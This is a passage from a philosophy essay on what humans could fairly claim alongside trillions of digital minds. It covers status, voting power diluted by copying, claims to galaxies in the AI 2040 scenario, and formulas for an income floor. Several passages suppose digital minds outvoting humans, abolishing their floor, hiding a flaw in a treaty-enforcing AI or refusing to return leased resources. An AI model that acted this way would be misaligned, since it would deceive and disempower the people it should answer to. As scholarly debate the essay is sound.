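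These are hypothetical choices, and people may be too embarrassed to answer honestly. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, tried to get around that by offering 4,934 Americans a bonus for correctly guessing which option most people would choose. The options varied a person's own income, the average income, and what others believed the person's income to be. Based on these guesses, people would give up 0.164% of their income to lower the average by 1%, and 0.259% to have others believe they were 1% richer. The researchers estimate that privately knowing you are richer matters at most about a fifth as much as having other people think so. When participants stated their own preferences, without a bonus, they claimed to prefer looking poorer.

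### Whether digital minds would count as rivals

The German survey defined "others" as the average person in society. A respondent would naturally picture colleagues, neighbors and cousins. We can only guess whether humans would ever count digital minds among these others, but there are some reasons to think that many would not.

If people mostly want to look successful, much depends on whom they want to impress. A man whose friends are all human can be the richest of them, however much a digital mind owns. Chess is a small precedent, since players still care intensely about their ranking among humans even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. The American participants also preferred, on average, a world in which their peers got better grades, presumably because it is good to live among capable people. Humans might feel the same about living among very capable machines.

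The reassurance is weaker if digital minds become people's friends, bosses and teachers, because they would then be part of the audience. A woman might accept that her closest friend, a digital mind, is cleverer than she is, but still mind very much that it finds her dull.

Social life may also change how much rank matters. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the link between income rank and well-being was more than three times as strong in the most materialistic countries and about 80% weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement. The study can't show that civic engagement protects people from feeling poor, but it suggests that the pain of low rank varies with social conditions.

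None of this helps humans in court or at an auction. A human who never thinks about digital minds still loses a house by the sea if one of them bids more for it.

### Standing as an equal

In the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's sense of equality, a person can lose every competition and still be the equal of the winners. Her *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) attacks luck egalitarianism, the view that justice should compensate people for undeserved bad luck. She thought it insulted the people it meant to help, because it would compensate them for being inferior in talent or personality. On her account, egalitarian movements have been fighting oppression, in which some people dominate, exploit or exclude others. She counts two people as equals when each accepts a duty to justify his actions by principles acceptable to the other, and neither has to grovel to be heard.

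On this view, the reason for a payment matters as well as its size. Officials could tell humans that they receive their 10 kilowatts as a citizen's share of a common enterprise, or because they are slow and expensive and everyone feels sorry for them. Anderson would object to the second message, which expresses what she calls "contemptuous pity".

She would also object to a floor that the majority could cancel whenever it liked, because she thinks equals do not live at the mercy of others, even of a kind master who never uses his power. On this test, a modest floor that humans could defend might be better than a lavish one they could not.

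Anderson's own guarantee resembles a threshold. Citizens are entitled to whatever they need to stand as equals throughout their lives, so everyone must be able to read, but not everyone needs a doctorate in literature. She applies this to people's roles as human beings, as participants in production, and as citizens. Food, shelter and medicine would largely secure the first. The second is harder to guarantee, because she includes fair value for one's labour and recognition of one's contribution. If digital minds do every job better and more cheaply, the fair value of human labour may be close to nothing, and an income can't provide the recognition.

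Humans might also struggle to keep equal standing as citizens. Anderson thinks equals owe each other a respectful hearing, and that we may exclude someone from discussion only if they have shown that they can't or won't take part properly. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a human who takes ten minutes to reply has been silent for almost a week. This slowness wouldn't make the human incompetent, but a busy majority might stop waiting. Anderson also rejects the idea that there is a lower type of person who can only follow moral commands that others discover. Digital minds that were much better at moral reasoning than we are might come to see humans that way, even if they treated us gently.

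### Outvoted

Anderson insists that every citizen have the same number of votes. With 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, equal votes would give humans about 0.1% of the electorate. Humans voting as a single bloc could decide an election only if the digital minds split more evenly than 50.05 to 49.95. Digital minds that voted independently might occasionally split that evenly, but copies of one mind are likely to agree.

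A constitution could require more than a simple majority to change the floor, but this would not delay a change for long if copying were unrestricted. A billion digital minds that doubled every month, as in the earlier basic-income example, would match the human vote after three months and hold two-thirds of all votes after four. They would have 90% shortly after six months and 99% within ten months.

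Bostrom and Shulman conclude that if people can manufacture loyal voters in bulk, a democracy has to change its voting rules or control who may create new minds. They suggest, for example, limiting the political power of illegally made copies so that nobody gains by making them. The rule that a person must share one vote with his copies doesn't work for minds built by a company, because a company has no vote to share and its minds would start with none. Giving each of them a full vote would again let their makers manufacture voters, while giving them none would leave billions of thinking adults without a say.

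Besides losing power in a hostile takeover, humans might hand it over willingly, as Lucius Caviola, who with Saad surveyed specialists on digital minds, described in 2025. He distinguishes digital minds that are content to serve from those that want to run their own lives. People might come to see the second kind as deserving rights, and courts might extend existing laws to them before any legislature had debated it. Humans could own very capable digital servants and still lose every vote, because among digital minds only the self-governing ones would be citizens.

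The new majority could even share our values. Caviola asks what we would do if giving a whole group of people good lives cost a trillion dollars. We would help up to a point, and then perhaps let the group die out humanely. He doesn't recommend this, but his point is that digital minds who thought as we do might reach the same conclusion about us if we cost enough compared with them.

He also lists reasons why digital minds might be generous, and these fit the minorities in the table. They might look after us as their ancestors, as families look after elderly relatives. They might find us interesting, as we find rare species interesting, or respect our position as part of an established order, as the British respect their monarch's. Only a separate motive, respect and cooperation, comes close to how disabled people have asked to be treated.

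#### Locking the floor in

Another option is to take the floor out of politics. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties build to permanently enforce an agreement, such as one protecting minority rights. If both sides build the bot together, the more capable side might hide a flaw in it. They suggest that the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side inspect it, but this works only if the less capable side can build a bot good enough to do the job. Humans would have the best chance of doing that early, before digital minds became far more capable than them.

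The lock would also have to be extraordinarily strong. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and expropriations might keep happening at their historical rate, but measured in the time digital minds experience. Suppose a society goes through one serious upheaval per century of experienced time. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than ours, an upheaval would come about every five weeks, and a human who lived to 80 would have to survive about 800 of them.

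A locked floor would protect humans from a hostile majority, but it would still leave others to decide everything except the floor.

### Building status into the threshold

A sufficientarian can reply that humans who are dominated or despised don't have enough, so a properly drawn threshold already covers relative status. There are two main ways to draw such a threshold.

The simpler way is a relative threshold, such as 60% of the median. This works badly when most minds are digital. If we measure energy and the typical digital mind runs on 21 watts, the threshold is about 13 watts, roughly an eighth of what a human body needs as food, so a human living at the threshold would starve. If we measure welfare and the typical digital mind is at 1,000, the threshold is 600, while the best possible life on Crisp's scale is about 101. Humans would then always count as deprived, and if the needy had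 lexical priority, this would justify unlimited spending on people who could never reach the threshold. We could compare humans only with one another, but then the threshold would not reflect their rank among digital minds.

A relative threshold may also not be a sufficiency threshold at all. Basili and colleagues prove that the rules for judging who has enough are exactly those with three properties: more of a good never counts against you, the same standard applies to everyone, and whether you have enough doesn't depend on what other people have (separability). A line drawn at a fraction of the median violates separability.

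Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, take the more promising approach. They say that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life, such as health, education, respectful social relations and political freedom. They count pressure as significant if it would hold back any normal human being. Each area has its own threshold, and extra success in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

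In most areas, how much you need in order to have enough doesn't depend on what others have. Your housing is no less adequate because someone else has a palace. Axelsen and Nielsen think status and political influence are different, because having enough of them requires equal or almost equal shares. They imagine a society that gives aristocrats two votes each and everyone else one. The commoners still have the vote they had before, but they have less influence, and the law now officially treats them as lesser citizens. Axelsen and Nielsen think this is wrong because it leaves the commoners with too little, not because inequality is wrong in itself.

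Temkin describes an employer who rejects an applicant because of his race, and thinks this is unjust even though the applicant is well off. Axelsen and Nielsen answer with the same reasoning. They agree that the rejection is unjust, but because discrimination attacks the applicant's social standing, which money can't make up for.

Their theory can satisfy separability if we measure people's influence and respect instead of counting their votes. Counting votes violates separability because the value of one vote depends on how many votes other people have. A measure of a person's influence already includes that effect.

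For a human minority, this is an improvement on a bare income. It would rule out giving digital minds more votes per head than humans, and treating humans as second-class citizens. It would not give humans control. Each human would have the same influence as each digital mind, which is no grounds for complaint on this theory, and humans as a group would still be outvoted. A majority vote to abolish the floor would be wrong under the theory, but the theory gives humans no means of stopping it.

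This kind of sufficiency might also require more than its defenders expect. If paid work is a central area of life, competition from digital minds would hold back any normal human, and all of us would be under duress. Sufficiency would then require reserving some jobs for humans or finding a substitute for work. And if great wealth buys political influence, keeping influence nearly equal may require limits on wealth above the floor, or at least strict rules about what it can buy. This kind of sufficiency becomes harder to distinguish from equality as more areas of life turn out to be positional.

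### Rank for humans, a lower caste for digital minds

To give humans half the votes in a world of 8 trillion digital minds, each human would need 1,000 votes for every one a digital mind has. Humans would then be like the aristocrats in Axelsen and Nielsen's example, but with an advantage 500 times as large.

The principle of substrate non-discrimination, which denies that the material of a mind affects its moral status, makes it very hard to defend giving humans a higher status than digital minds. If a woman's brain is emulated, and the emulation has the same abilities and conscious experience as she does, the two have the same moral status under the principle. A law that gives one of them 1,000 votes and the other a single vote ranks them by what they are made of. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that kind of discrimination would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Anderson would presumably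 reject the law, because she bases equality on the capacities to take moral responsibility, cooperate on just terms and form a conception of a good life, which many digital minds could have.

Bostrom and Shulman see the main purpose of the principle as preventing digital minds from becoming an abused "subordinate caste". They allow that it may need limits to be politically workable, and they deny that equal status always means equal treatment. Different needs can justify different payments, so humans may get more energy than digital minds. A promise to the first generation of humans can justify keeping a floor. The ease of copying can justify special rules about reproduction and about the votes of mass-produced minds, but none of these reasons implies that humans should have higher status.

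Humans might instead appeal to power. On some contractarian theories, justice reflects what parties would agree to given their bargaining strength. As Shulman and Bostrom note, these theories could entitle humans to a large share while we have the stronger bargaining position, but would entitle us to very little once we lost it.

A ceremonial rank like the Royal Family's looks less harmful. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the pleasure humans take in relative status is inherently scarce, since one person's rise is another's fall. Designers might get around this by building digital minds that do not care about rank, so that humans could have precedence everywhere without making any digital mind worse off. But people have long feared a society that breeds some of its members to enjoy deferring to their betters, and such a society would be unacceptable even if the breeding worked. Shulman and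 Bostrom also doubt that consent is a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an enormous underclass.

Humans can fairly ask for something narrower than rank, such as equal votes on shared matters and a veto over changes to their own floor. Some constitutions similarly let minorities veto laws about their language or schools. The veto would give humans no power over how digital minds live. It would still be a privilege, and hard to justify if the floor used resources that digital minds needed to survive.

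Caviola suggests separating the two groups more completely. Humans might govern Earth while digital minds governed themselves everywhere else. Digital minds could visit or work on Earth without voting there, as foreigners do now. This avoids most of the trouble about rank because neither group would rule the other. But if some digital minds lived on Earth permanently and ran its hospitals and power stations for generations without a vote, they would look more like the caste that Bostrom and Shulman want to prevent than like foreign visitors.

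## Claims to stars and galaxies: future options

If humans governed Earth and digital minds governed everywhere else, as Caviola suggests, humans would give up almost all of the universe. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. People with a comfortable floor might not miss the rest for centuries. If they later wanted some of it, it would already belong to digital minds.

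Future options are choices that stay open to people or their descendants, whether or not they want to use them now. A floor protects few of these options because it provides the kind of life that seemed sufficient when the guarantee was written.

Nobody can buy a star today. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, and lawyers disagree about what this means for private owners. Salter (2026) reports in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that on 3 November 2026 the White House proclaimed the solar system open to development and a permanent presence by American citizens. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner has said he is saving money to buy galaxies, according to *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026).

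### The space plan in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes such purchases seriously in *AI 2040*, a scenario it released in July 2026. In this year-by-year story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way), and the world puts off building it until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not expect events to follow it.

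The scenario's epilogue and a supplement on space governance discuss who should own the rest of the universe. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the team kept this material out of the main story. They feared that officials in Washington would think it too strange to read about which kind of auction should allocate galaxies.

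Critics of the epilogue describe a scheme in which everyone gets a claim to part of the reachable universe and may sell it. Rich people could buy claims with their assets on Earth, so the distribution of wealth just before superintelligence would help determine who owns the galaxies permanently. Owners could run their territory much as they liked, within rules such as a ban on slavery and torture.

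Somebody would have to enforce those rules across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes the supplement's suggestion that every probe sent to settle another star should carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing others' resources. Forethought argues that the nightwatchman must already be there because, if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, the neighbours might need millions of years to hear about it and respond.

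In *AI 2040 Plan A*, the online discussion that accompanied the release, one of the scenario's authors explained the scenario's level of detail. This author thinks advanced AIs may be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, and that people should mostly leave them to the AIs, but the team wanted to show what a solution might look like. Another participant defended letting owners live as they please, arguing that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values will fill the universe, and that people learned from the wars of religion that agreeing to live and let live works better.

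### The price of a galaxy

One rough estimate from early 2026 is that about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way are within reach, and that each would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today. At the upper price, the galaxies together would be worth about $500 trillion, as much as everything people own on Earth, and at the lower price 1% of that. If they sold for much less, whoever held power a thousand years later would probably declare the sale unfair and reverse it.

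An equal division among 8 billion people gives each of them 2.5 galaxies.

| Price of a galaxy | Price of one person's share | Price of everything in reach |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $625 | $5 trillion |
| $13,000 | $32,500 | $260 trillion |
| $25,000 | $62,500 | $500 trillion |

The estimator had little confidence in these numbers, and they are best read as a range of possible prices. The $16 trillion that billionaires own would buy every galaxy three times over at the lowest price, but only about 3% of them at the highest.

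A reader in the *AI 2040* discussion doubted that most people could sell their claims, because giving one to everybody would flood the market and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. That is right at the top of the price range, where buying everyone out would take all the assets in the world. But when sellers outnumber buyers, the price usually falls until buyers can afford what is on offer, so a flooded market is as much a reason to expect low prices as few sales.

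People who have enough might still sell their claims to galaxies, even for very little, because a generous floor does not give them positional goods such as a house by the sea. In *AI 2040*, governments pay everyone a dividend that soon reaches more than a million dollars a year, so nobody would need to sell for food or rent. But a man who has never thought about galaxies might happily swap his claim for a better chance at the house. If all his neighbours do the same, they bid up the price of the same few houses, and most of them end up with neither a house by the sea nor a claim to the galaxies.

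### A thousand galaxies or one

Soon after the epilogue's release, a critic argued that even people who are rich by present standards should refuse small, permanent shares of space. Extra luxuries quickly stop mattering much, but usable energy eventually limits how long people can live and how much computing power their minds can have, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much of it as one. On this view, the owner of one galaxy must die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand because of how wealth happened to be distributed in a single decade.

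The stars of the Milky Way shine with roughly 10³⁷ watts. Someone who could store ten billion years of that light and used 10 kilowatts could live on it for about 10⁴³ years, and the light of a thousand such galaxies would last 10⁴⁶ years. Accidents would end almost any life long before then. A person with a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year lives for a million years on average, and in that time uses less energy than the Sun gives off in a billionth of a second. The difference between one galaxy and a thousand therefore matters only to someone who has almost eliminated the risk of dying, or who wants to use energy far faster, perhaps by running many copies of themselves.

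A person with one galaxy has far more options than a person on a bare floor of 10 kilowatts, who can do only what that much power allows. The galaxy's owner can live for a million years, raise a large family and change his mind about almost everything.

The critic also points out that a rule of keeping whatever you hold when superintelligence arrives rewards people for grabbing as much as possible beforehand, and for fighting safety measures that might delay their gains. According to the critic, the supplement recognises this danger. The critic doubts that its partial answer, setting aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically, would change many people's behaviour.

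#### Claims that nobody can sell

The critic's main remedy is to forbid any transfer of the claims, including through long leases or use as collateral. Laws already forbid some transfers. Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits, most countries ban the sale of organs, and nobody may sell himself into slavery. The critic cites Russia as a warning. After the Soviet Union fell, the government gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

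The obvious objection is that a ban blocks trades that would make both sides better off. To see how much welfare this might lose, suppose a woman has a comfortable floor and no use for her claim today. There is a 10% chance that in a few centuries she will want it badly, when it would be worth 100 units of welfare to her. Otherwise it will be worth only what she can get for it, which is 2 units whether she trades it now or later.

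| What she does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Sells now | 2 |
| Holds a claim that she can never sell | 10 |
| Waits until she knows what she wants, then sells or keeps it | 11.8 |

The ban leaves her 1.8 units worse off than waiting would, but much better off than selling now, and it would still be better than selling now at any chance above 2%. Economists call the advantage of waiting for information before an irreversible step "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out a version of it in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land.

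According to the critic, the supplement considers a waiting period before people could sell, but calls it somewhat paternalistic. On the figures above, a waiting period is the best rule if people choose well once it ends. That is risky to assume when the buyers are digital minds that think thousands of times faster than the sellers and have studied each of them. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion suggested a gentler protection, in which an AI should warn people whenever they would certainly later wish they had been warned. People would remain free to sell, but only those who trusted the AI would benefit.

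### Whether anyone would honour the deeds

All of this assumes that a claim issued in the 2040s will still mean something afterwards. *On owning galaxies* rejects that assumption, arguing that people who expect shares in AI companies to soon be exchangeable for moons and galaxies fail to imagine how different the future could be.

A commenter on *On owning galaxies* described one way existing institutions could survive. Companies may train superintelligent AIs much as they train today's assistants, to serve users well, obey national law and defer to a corporate board that would later include the government. Policymakers would then ask these AIs how to reach the far future safely, and the AIs would give them excellent advice. Property laws could carry over because nobody had replaced them. This scenario depends on the AIs doing as they are told.

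The objection applies to floors as well, since a guaranteed income is also a legal right that someone more powerful could ignore. But a floor costs so little that digital minds who cared only slightly about humans might keep paying for it. They would have a much stronger motive to cancel a title to millions of galaxies. The estimate of galaxy prices likewise assumes that later rulers would reverse a sale that looked too good for the buyers. Humans who want a lasting claim may therefore do better to ask for a small one.

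### Humans as the people without a claim

The critic was worried about inequality between rich and poor humans. If most minds are digital, humanity as a whole could be in the position of the poor, even if all humans had equal shares. For example, 8 billion humans could have a permanent floor on Earth and no claim to anything beyond it.

Humans without a claim on space would first lose room for descendants. If medicine ended death from old age, a population in which each couple had two children would add 8 billion people every generation. After a thousand years there would be about 270 billion humans. At 10 kilowatts each they would use 2,700 terawatts, and if that power came from fusion, the waste heat would warm the planet more than a doubling of carbon dioxide does. Long before then, people would have to have fewer children or live on less. If the population grew exponentially, a claim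 on space would only postpone this. At 1% growth a year, 0.01% of the Sun's output would support everyone at 10 kilowatts for about 2,000 years, and its entire output would do so for about 900 years more.

Some humans might want to become digital minds themselves. If a digital mind needs 21 watts to run at ordinary speed, a person who had moved to a computer could run at almost 500 times that speed on a human's floor. But if the digital minds around them ran at ten thousand times ordinary speed, joining their conversations would take about 210 kilowatts, or 21 times the floor.

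People's wants may also change for reasons other than keeping up with others. Someone who is content with a garden and a few friends at 80 may be bored with them at 800. Frankfurt's test is whether it is reasonable to be content with what one has, and a young person can judge that only for the life he expects. The *AI 2040* discussion includes a related worry, that believers will tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful to a religion forever and that the practice will spread as people compete to look devout. Selling a claim permanently similarly binds one's later self.

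Perhaps the most serious loss is the power to correct a mistake. Suppose humans hand over the stars to billions of digital minds that seem happy, then learn that most of them feel nothing. Specialists cannot rule this out, and the calculations that made the handover look generous would have included welfare that did not exist. If humans had kept even a modest holding elsewhere, they could start again with it; otherwise, they could only ask the new owners to reconsider.

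The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years away, so a claim to it would not affect anyone's plans this century. Holdings in the solar system would decide humanity's bargaining position, because humans who owned a distant galaxy but nothing near the Sun would rely on others to carry them there. *How to make the future better* gives the ability to grab unowned resources in the solar system as one reason space governance could be important, and *3 stages of competition for the long term future* includes the argument that even a one-year delay in starting an exponential industrial boom could be decisive.

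### Options as part of having enough

A sufficientarian can try to account for this by saying that people without options do not have enough. This reply has respectable support from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that nobody can lead an autonomous life without an adequate range of options, and adequacy is a threshold. A man locked in a house, with every need met and a warder who brings him whatever he asks for, still lacks adequate options, and more food would not supply them.

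Guaranteeing people an adequate range of options gives humans only a weak claim to space. The guarantee can be fully met, and most of the options that matter to a human life, such as whom to marry, what work to do and where to live, are available on one planet. A woman who cannot own the Andromeda galaxy still has plenty of ways to live. A sufficientarian who said she needed as many options as the richest digital mind to have enough would be an egalitarian about options.

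Having children is a better case. Most people would count it among the central areas of human life, and a floor that left no room for it after a few centuries would put people under the kind of pressure that Axelsen and Nielsen's theory forbids. So the threshold could include some room for descendants. That room could hardly be unlimited, because digital minds may want descendants too, and there are good reasons, described in earlier sections, to limit how fast they copy themselves.

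Uncertainty about the threshold gives the sufficientarian a more promising argument for holding reserves. The critic of *AI 2040* notes that people in rich countries rarely die in famines now but still die of poverty because they can't afford a drug or a home. Ending the old dangers exposed new ones, and nobody can say today what a person will need to have enough at the age of 3,000. If the threshold turns out to be ten times higher than we thought, the guarantors will need ten times the resources, and by then other owners may hold all of them. Reserves would insure against having set the threshold too low.

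But humans could have this kind of insurance without owning stars or galaxies. A promise from digital minds to raise the floor whenever humans need more would cover the same risk, if they kept it. The sufficientarian case for a human claim on space therefore depends on doubts that they would keep it, and the previous section gave reasons for such doubts.

The resources needed for this insurance are hardly an obstacle. Giving a star to every living human would use about 8% of the stars in the Milky Way, or one in every 250 billion stars across 20 billion galaxies. Giving a star to each of 8 trillion digital minds as well would take about 80 galaxies.

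### Whether idle stars wrong anyone

Starlight that nobody collects is lost for good. If humans claim a star and leave it unused, they waste energy every second that could support an enormous amount of life. Whether this wrongs anybody depends on who misses out.

Digital minds who already exist and lack the energy to go on living have a strong complaint against humans who hold an unused star. What humans might want in a thousand years seems a weak reason to keep the star while such minds shut down, and lexical priority for the needy would decide the case in the minds' favor.

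Digital minds who already have enough have a weaker claim. On a pure sufficientarian view, they are no more entitled to the surplus than comfortable humans are, so humans do them no injustice by keeping some of it in reserve.

Some minds would exist only if somebody used the star. If it goes unused, a total utilitarian counts every one of them as a loss. Many other people think we do not wrong someone by failing to create them, and on that view, leaving a star unused wrongs nobody if no one is waiting for it.

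The expansion of the universe carries roughly four of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of range each year, so waiting a thousand years would lose about 4,000 of them, or one in 5 million. Forethought thinks it may be worth delaying the first probes so that people can reflect on the rules the nightwatchmen will enforce. Even a utilitarian could accept this delay if the reflection made the outcome a tiny fraction better. But they would find it much harder to leave the Sun's energy unused, because it could be supporting minds within years.

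### Permanent shares, later rounds and rights of return

The critic's other remedy is to allocate space in stages. The first 1,000 light-years would go to owners now, and some future competition or civic process would allocate each further shell of space. According to the critic, the supplement mentions a similar scheme that would distribute 10% of resources now, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium.

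The division of the Americas is a cautionary example of deciding too soon. *Carving up the future* recalls that Spain and Portugal agreed on a dividing line within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, when they had no maps and did not agree that he had found a new continent. The people who already lived there had no part in the treaty, just as digital minds who do not exist yet would have no part in the agreement if humans hurried to divide the galaxies among themselves.

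Later rounds give a poor human a second chance, but they may shrink the share that goes to humans as a group if humans become a minority. Suppose that each round gives everyone alive an equal share, that the first round allocates a tenth of the total when only humans exist, and that 8 trillion digital minds exist by the second. Humans would receive all of the first tenth and about 0.1% of the rest, or roughly 10.1% of the total. If the entire allocation had waited until the second round, they would have received 0.1%, and less if digital minds kept multiplying. The critic would treat all the clones of one person as a single claimant, but, as with votes, that rule would not cover minds that companies build.

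*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends making major new institutions temporary, so that members must renew them after a set period. Its precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Members joined under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join an American-led project. Humans might persuade digital minds to join an institution in the same way, but humans would have less bargaining power in the second negotiation.

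Under a right of return, digital minds could from the start use starlight reserved for humans that would otherwise be lost, and humans could take back a stated share after giving notice. Digital tenants could leave more easily than human ones, because they could send themselves elsewhere as data or run more slowly until they found room. They would still need somewhere to go, so the lease would have to limit how many minds settle at the star.

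| Arrangement | Who uses the resources now | What humans keep | Main danger to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent shares they can sell | Owners and buyers | Whatever they have not sold | Selling early and cheaply |
| Permanent shares they cannot sell | Human owners, or nobody | A fixed share | A later majority cancels it |
| Delayed allocation | Nobody, if the ban on early settlement holds | A part in later rounds | Digital minds outnumber them by then |
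| Right of return | Digital minds | The power to reclaim a stated share | The tenants refuse to leave |

In the best-known lease of this kind, Britain leased Hong Kong's New Territories from China for 99 years in 1898 and returned them on time in 1997. But China was weak when it signed and strong when the lease ran out. Human landlords would grow weaker relative to their tenants, and by the time they wanted their star back, the tenants might be too powerful for anyone to evict.

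A right of return depends on an enforcer that does not grow weaker along with the humans, such as Forethought's nightwatchman. Forethought would let voters everywhere change the nightwatchmen's rules, because a bad code that nobody could alter would be a disaster. But if humans cast only one vote in a thousand, their digital tenants could vote away their rights as landlords. Humans could ask for their share to be one of the few rules that no vote can change. A mistake in that rule would then be hard to correct, which is a reason to keep the share small. Even 0.01% of the reachable galaxies, the proportion in Policy C, would give each living human about 25 million stars.

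## A fixed income or a share of output: growth

If humans left the stars to others and asked only for a good income every year, they would have to decide how that income should change as the economy grows. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States gives its citizens an income that grows enormously.

In the scenario, AI systems become able to do most office work, and the government replaces the lost wages with a yearly payment called the citizen's dividend. In Scott Alexander's account for Astral Codex Ten, the dividend follows the production of computing power. It starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Benzinga's report on the published scenario, *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, gives different figures, with the dividend rising from $45,000 in 2032 to $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by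 2040. In either version, a floor fixed in real terms at the opening amount would soon be small compared with the dividend. Alexander's $25,000 is less than 2% of the dividend two years later.

The money comes from fees that companies pay for permits to run computers and robots. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the scenario, countries agree to let their economies grow by no more than one doubling a year. That allows at most fourfold growth between 2033 and 2035, while Alexander's dividend grows 64-fold, so the dividend isn't a constant share of output. It can grow faster than the economy for a while because machines are taking over human work. Their share of all work by value rises from about 20% in 2032 to about 85% in 2035, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Once machines do nearly all the work, the dividend can't keep growing faster than output.

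The fees also depend on permits staying scarce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy where the owners of a fixed stock of computers eventually earn almost nothing from them, because better technology makes each one so productive. The owners keep earning only if capacity limits how much people can buy. Séb Krier, a critic of the scenario, calls the permit income "state-administered scarcity rents" and doubts that it could pay every American $1 million a year by 2035. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* objects that he never engages with the reasoning behind the growth forecast.

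The dividend is for American adults. People in other countries get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. Hamamoto says the scenario's writers regard this arrangement as a concession to politics rather than as fair. An American's payment therefore rises from about 38 times the average payment abroad in 2032 to about 111 times in 2035.

### Three ways to set the income

An indexed floor is a guarantee that rises or falls with some quantity. The dividend follows computing power, but a government could instead index the floor to average income or total output, or leave it unindexed. Let *Y* be total output in a given year, *N* the number of minds of every kind, *H* the number of humans, and *h* the income each human receives, with *Y* and *h* in real terms. *F*, *k* and *s* are constants chosen at the start.

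- Fixed amount: *h* = *F*
- Fraction of average income: *h* = *k* × *Y*/*N*
- Share of total output: *h* = *s* × *Y*/*H*

Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, output is $80 quadrillion a year, and each human gets $100,000. Humans then receive 1% of output, and each human's income is ten times the average across humans and digital minds, so *k* is 10. Suppose also that the number of humans stays the same, output grows 50% a year, and the digital population doubles every year. This growth in output is slower than in *AI 2040*, where the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year.

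| Rule | Income per human after 10 years | After 20 years | Humans' share of output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0.0003% |
| Fraction of average income | $5,600 | $317 | 0.000001% |
| Share of output | $5.8 million | $333 million | 1% |

Over 20 years, output grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325. Dividing 1% by 3,325 gives the 0.0003% in the first row, and multiplying $100,000 by 3,325 gives the $333 million in the last. Average income changes by a factor of 1.5/2, or 0.75, each year. Since 0.75²⁰ is about 0.0032, the second rule cuts human income to about 0.3% of its starting value.

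The average falls because the population grows faster than output. By the end, digital minds have about $31 each, which may be plenty if the cost of running one has fallen just as fast, but the cost of keeping a human alive doesn't fall in that way. If the digital population grew by 25% a year instead of doubling, the same rule would give each human $3.8 million after 20 years. Under this rule, whether humans are rich or starving depends on how quickly other people copy digital minds.

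The fixed amount has a weakness too, because "real terms" depends on which prices we count. Hamamoto cites the scenario's warning, in a footnote, that automation makes manufactured goods cheap and land expensive. In Song's model, if everyone buys manufactured goods and then spends half of what remains on land, a group's share of land use is the average of its share of purchasing power and its share of land ownership. Humans who own no land and have 1% of purchasing power would get the use of 0.5% of the land. With the fixed amount, that would shrink to about 0.00015% after 20 years. Humans who owned all the land would keep the use of about half of it under any of the three rules, so owning land would protect them better than the income would.

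### What a pure sufficientarian can justify

A pure sufficientarian can justify the fixed amount directly, by setting *F* at the point where people have enough. He has to reject the average rule, at least as the only guarantee, because it lowers human incomes to $317 although human needs haven't changed. If average income were rising instead, he would have no reason to want human incomes to rise with it.

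He can accept some indexing. Adam Smith remarked in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a day labourer in most of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. What people need to take part in a society depends on the society. If humans came to need an expensive implant to follow a conversation at work, *F* should rise by the price of the implant. But that would tie the floor to the prices of particular things, not to total output, most of which could be spent on things that no human needs.

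He might also accept a share of output, like a reserve of stars, as insurance against setting the threshold too low. But a share is clumsy insurance. If output fell by 90%, 1% of it would give each human only $10,000. If output kept growing, each human would get hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which the threshold could not justify.

The fixed amount also gets easier to pay for as the economy grows. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI must become before the American government could fund a given transfer. At roughly today's rates of tax collection, a transfer of 11% of GDP needs AI about 5.6 times as productive at automated tasks as today's automation, and a transfer of 5% needs about 3.3 times. A fixed amount that starts at 11% of GDP will fall to 5% once the economy has slightly more than doubled, while a transfer set as a share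 of output stays at 11%.

### When only others grow richer

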